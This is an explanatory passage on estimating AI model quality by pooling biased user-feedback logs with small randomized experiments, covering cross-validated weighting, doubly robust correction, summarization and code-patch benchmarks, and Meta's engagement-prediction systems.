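Ridge regression, a standard way to reduce noise, pulls every coefficient toward zero. Jin and Syrgkanis show that when both the log's model and the true scores are linear in the same features, the correction pulls them toward the log's coefficients instead. With a single feature, it therefore beats the experiment alone only if the log's coefficient is closer to the truth than zero is. In the summary example, long summaries gain 10 points, but the log's estimate is a loss of 7. That estimate is off by 17 points and an estimate of zero is off by only 10, so ignoring the log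 would be better.

Pooling fits one scoring model to both sources by minimizing

(1 − λ) × average squared error in the experiment + λ × average squared error in the log,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose λ by holding out part of the experiment. For each candidate λ, they combine the rest of the experiment with the observational data, which here would be the log. They keep the λ whose estimates come closest to those from the held-out parts.

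To see how much this could gain, suppose the experiment's estimate has standard error s, and the log's has bias b and almost no noise. A weighted average of the two has an expected squared error of

(1 − λ)² × s² + λ² × b²,

and the best weight is λ = s² / (s² + b²). If the bias is 0.8 standard errors, that weight is 0.61 and reduces the squared error by 61%. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with a bias of about this size, cross-validation achieved a reduction of 10% to 35%. It can't do as well as the ideal weight because it has to judge the bias from the same small experiment that it is trying to improve. When the bias was about two standard errors, pooling made the squared error 1.2 to 1.8 times as large as using the experiment alone. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error still shrinks in proportion to the size of the experiment, however biased the other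 data are.

The main real example is a job-training program from the 1970s. In a randomized trial with 445 people, training raised annual earnings by $1,794. Comparing the trainees with people from a national survey, without adjusting for differences between the groups, gave a loss of $15,205. Cross-validation gave the survey almost no weight, and the estimate pooling the trial and the survey was $1,761.

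After adjustment for age, schooling, past earnings and other traits, the survey comparison gives a gain of $4, compared with $1,671 from the trial. This time cross-validation selected a λ of about 0.8, and the pooled estimate fell to $1,282. In a simulated version of this case with a known true effect, the typical error was $734 with pooling and $647 with the trial alone. Cross-validation can therefore exclude a log that is badly wrong but still include one that is moderately wrong, which is the more likely problem with a carefully adjusted chat log.

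### The summarization benchmark

Jin and Syrgkanis tested these methods on 20 systems' summaries of 48 difficult news articles. Sixteen systems were prompted versions of two Gemma 3 models, and the other four copied sentences from the article. A language model graded one stored summary of each article from each system. The researchers then simulated users with different priorities, who either chose a system or received one at random.

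The outcome is regret. For each test article, this is how far the recommended system's score falls below the best system's score.

| Average regret | 2,000 log records, 20 randomized labels | 2,000 log records, 200 labels | 20,000 log records, 20 labels | 20,000 log records, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Learned representation | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |
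| Corrected log | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Pooling | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |

Pooling did better than the experiment alone with 20 randomized labels and slightly worse with 200. This is the expected pattern, but the differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so its regret shouldn't depend on the log's size, but with 20 labels it was 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other. This 0.003 gap is larger than many of the differences between methods, which isn't surprising when each run had only about 10 test articles.

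Pooling also barely improved on using the log alone. The simulated self-selection seems to have made the recommendations only slightly worse, so this benchmark was a weak test of whether the methods can correct for a badly biased log.

The best method also depended on how the researchers measured success. In a related set of 24 comparisons, the corrected log was best at identifying the top systems every time but had the lowest regret in only six. A method can rank most systems correctly and still have higher regret if its few mistakes are large.

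### How the definition of a good reply changes the winner

The result also depended on the score. When Jin and Syrgkanis kept the same summaries but made the score closer to pass or fail, using the experiment alone gave lower average regret than pooling (0.0376 against 0.0423).

They explored this further with code patches that AI agents had written for real software bugs. Each patch had one grade for whether it fixed the bug and three others: for its size, for how localized its changes were and for how closely it stuck to the issue. The simulated log had 2,000 records and the simulated experiment had 100 labels. The researchers varied how much of the reward came from fixing the bug.

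When the reward ignored whether the patch worked, the learned representation did best, with regret 0.0039 lower than that of the best method that used the log's ratings. The two were about equal when fixing the bug had a quarter of the weight, and the representation's regret was 0.0415 higher when it had all the weight. In a linear fit, the representation's features, which described what a patch looked like, explained 35% of the variation in the reward that ignored whether the patch worked, but only 8% in the reward based entirely on fixing the bug.

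This suggests that, for chat, a representation built from style might predict thumbs-up well but be poor at predicting whether advice was correct. Among the methods that used the log's ratings, pooling and the log alone were often nearly tied, but the corrected log did worse throughout. When the reward ignored whether the patch worked, the corrected log's regret was about 0.05 higher than that of the log alone.

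### When doubly robust correction hurts

A scoring model's errors can favor one evaluated model over another. The doubly robust estimator corrects each evaluated model's average predicted score using the prediction errors on that model's randomized ratings. In the summarization benchmark, this correction often made the estimates of the models' values less accurate.

| Typical error with 20,000 log records | 100 labels, uncorrected | 100 labels, corrected | 800 labels, uncorrected | 800 labels, corrected |
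|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Learned representation | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Pooling | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

A hundred labels spread over 20 systems leaves about five per system, so the correction was mostly noise. It helped the methods that relied heavily on the log, because they had a lasting bias to remove, but it didn't help pooling until there were 800 labels. In a separate simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately oversimplified scoring model, the correction reduced the error from 0.074 to 0.035 with 400 labels and from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200. It is therefore worth using when each system has many ratings and the scoring model is clearly inadequate.

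Landesberg and Narayan also expected the doubly robust method to do better, but scoring fresh replies directly put 94.4% of pairs of configurations in the right order, compared with 94.1% for the doubly robust version. Their correction had a different weakness because it used reweighted logged replies instead of a randomized experiment. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of what those configurations would write.

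Stabilizing the importance weights raised the effective sample size above 80% of the log, but weighting alone still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly. A high effective sample size doesn't show that reweighting will work, because an evenly weighted log can still lack the replies that matter.

### Use in deployed products

No published field study appears to have used the full design. Jin and Syrgkanis use real model outputs in their benchmarks, but they simulate the users' choices and the random assignment. They list pairing a real deployment log with a randomized trial as future work.

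The closest application is the system that Li and colleagues built at Meta to predict engagement. Each candidate assistant answers 4,832 fixed prompts, most taken from the middle of recorded conversations. A classifier trained on production logs scores the answers, and a formula fitted to past A/B tests converts the difference in scores into a predicted change in engagement.

The experiments were essential because the classifier's raw scores often ranked versions from different capability tiers in the wrong order. In the first five experiments after the team finalized the formula, the raw scores were wrong on all 22 such comparisons. The formula corrected all of them, mainly through its term for the difference in tier.

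Meta's formula uses experiments much more coarsely than the theorem proposes. It learns how whole versions of an assistant compare, while r* is learned from reactions to individual replies. A correction for tier can't show which features of a reply the log-trained classifier misjudges. It also helps little when both versions belong to the same tier, as is common when choosing between training checkpoints or system prompts. In same-tier comparisons, the formula raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 63.0 to 66.7 out of 100, a gain that could be due to chance. If Meta still has the individual replies and return visits from its A/B tests, it could train the classifier on those, because users in the tests were randomly assigned a model instead of choosing one.

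Li and colleagues also had a simulated user continue the conversation beyond a single reply. On 130 comparisons, three simulated turns raised a differently calculated measure of precision and recall from 68.2 to 81.9, but they had chosen the number of turns using those same comparisons. On a broader set of 218, the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

Another Meta team relied less on its logs. Nie and colleagues trained models on production data to predict five user signals, including whether someone would continue chatting within 10 minutes or react with a thumbs-up. They found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering. Preferences from trained annotators remained the main reward for the company's AI characters. The team used only the continuation and thumbs-up predictions, and only to help select training examples.
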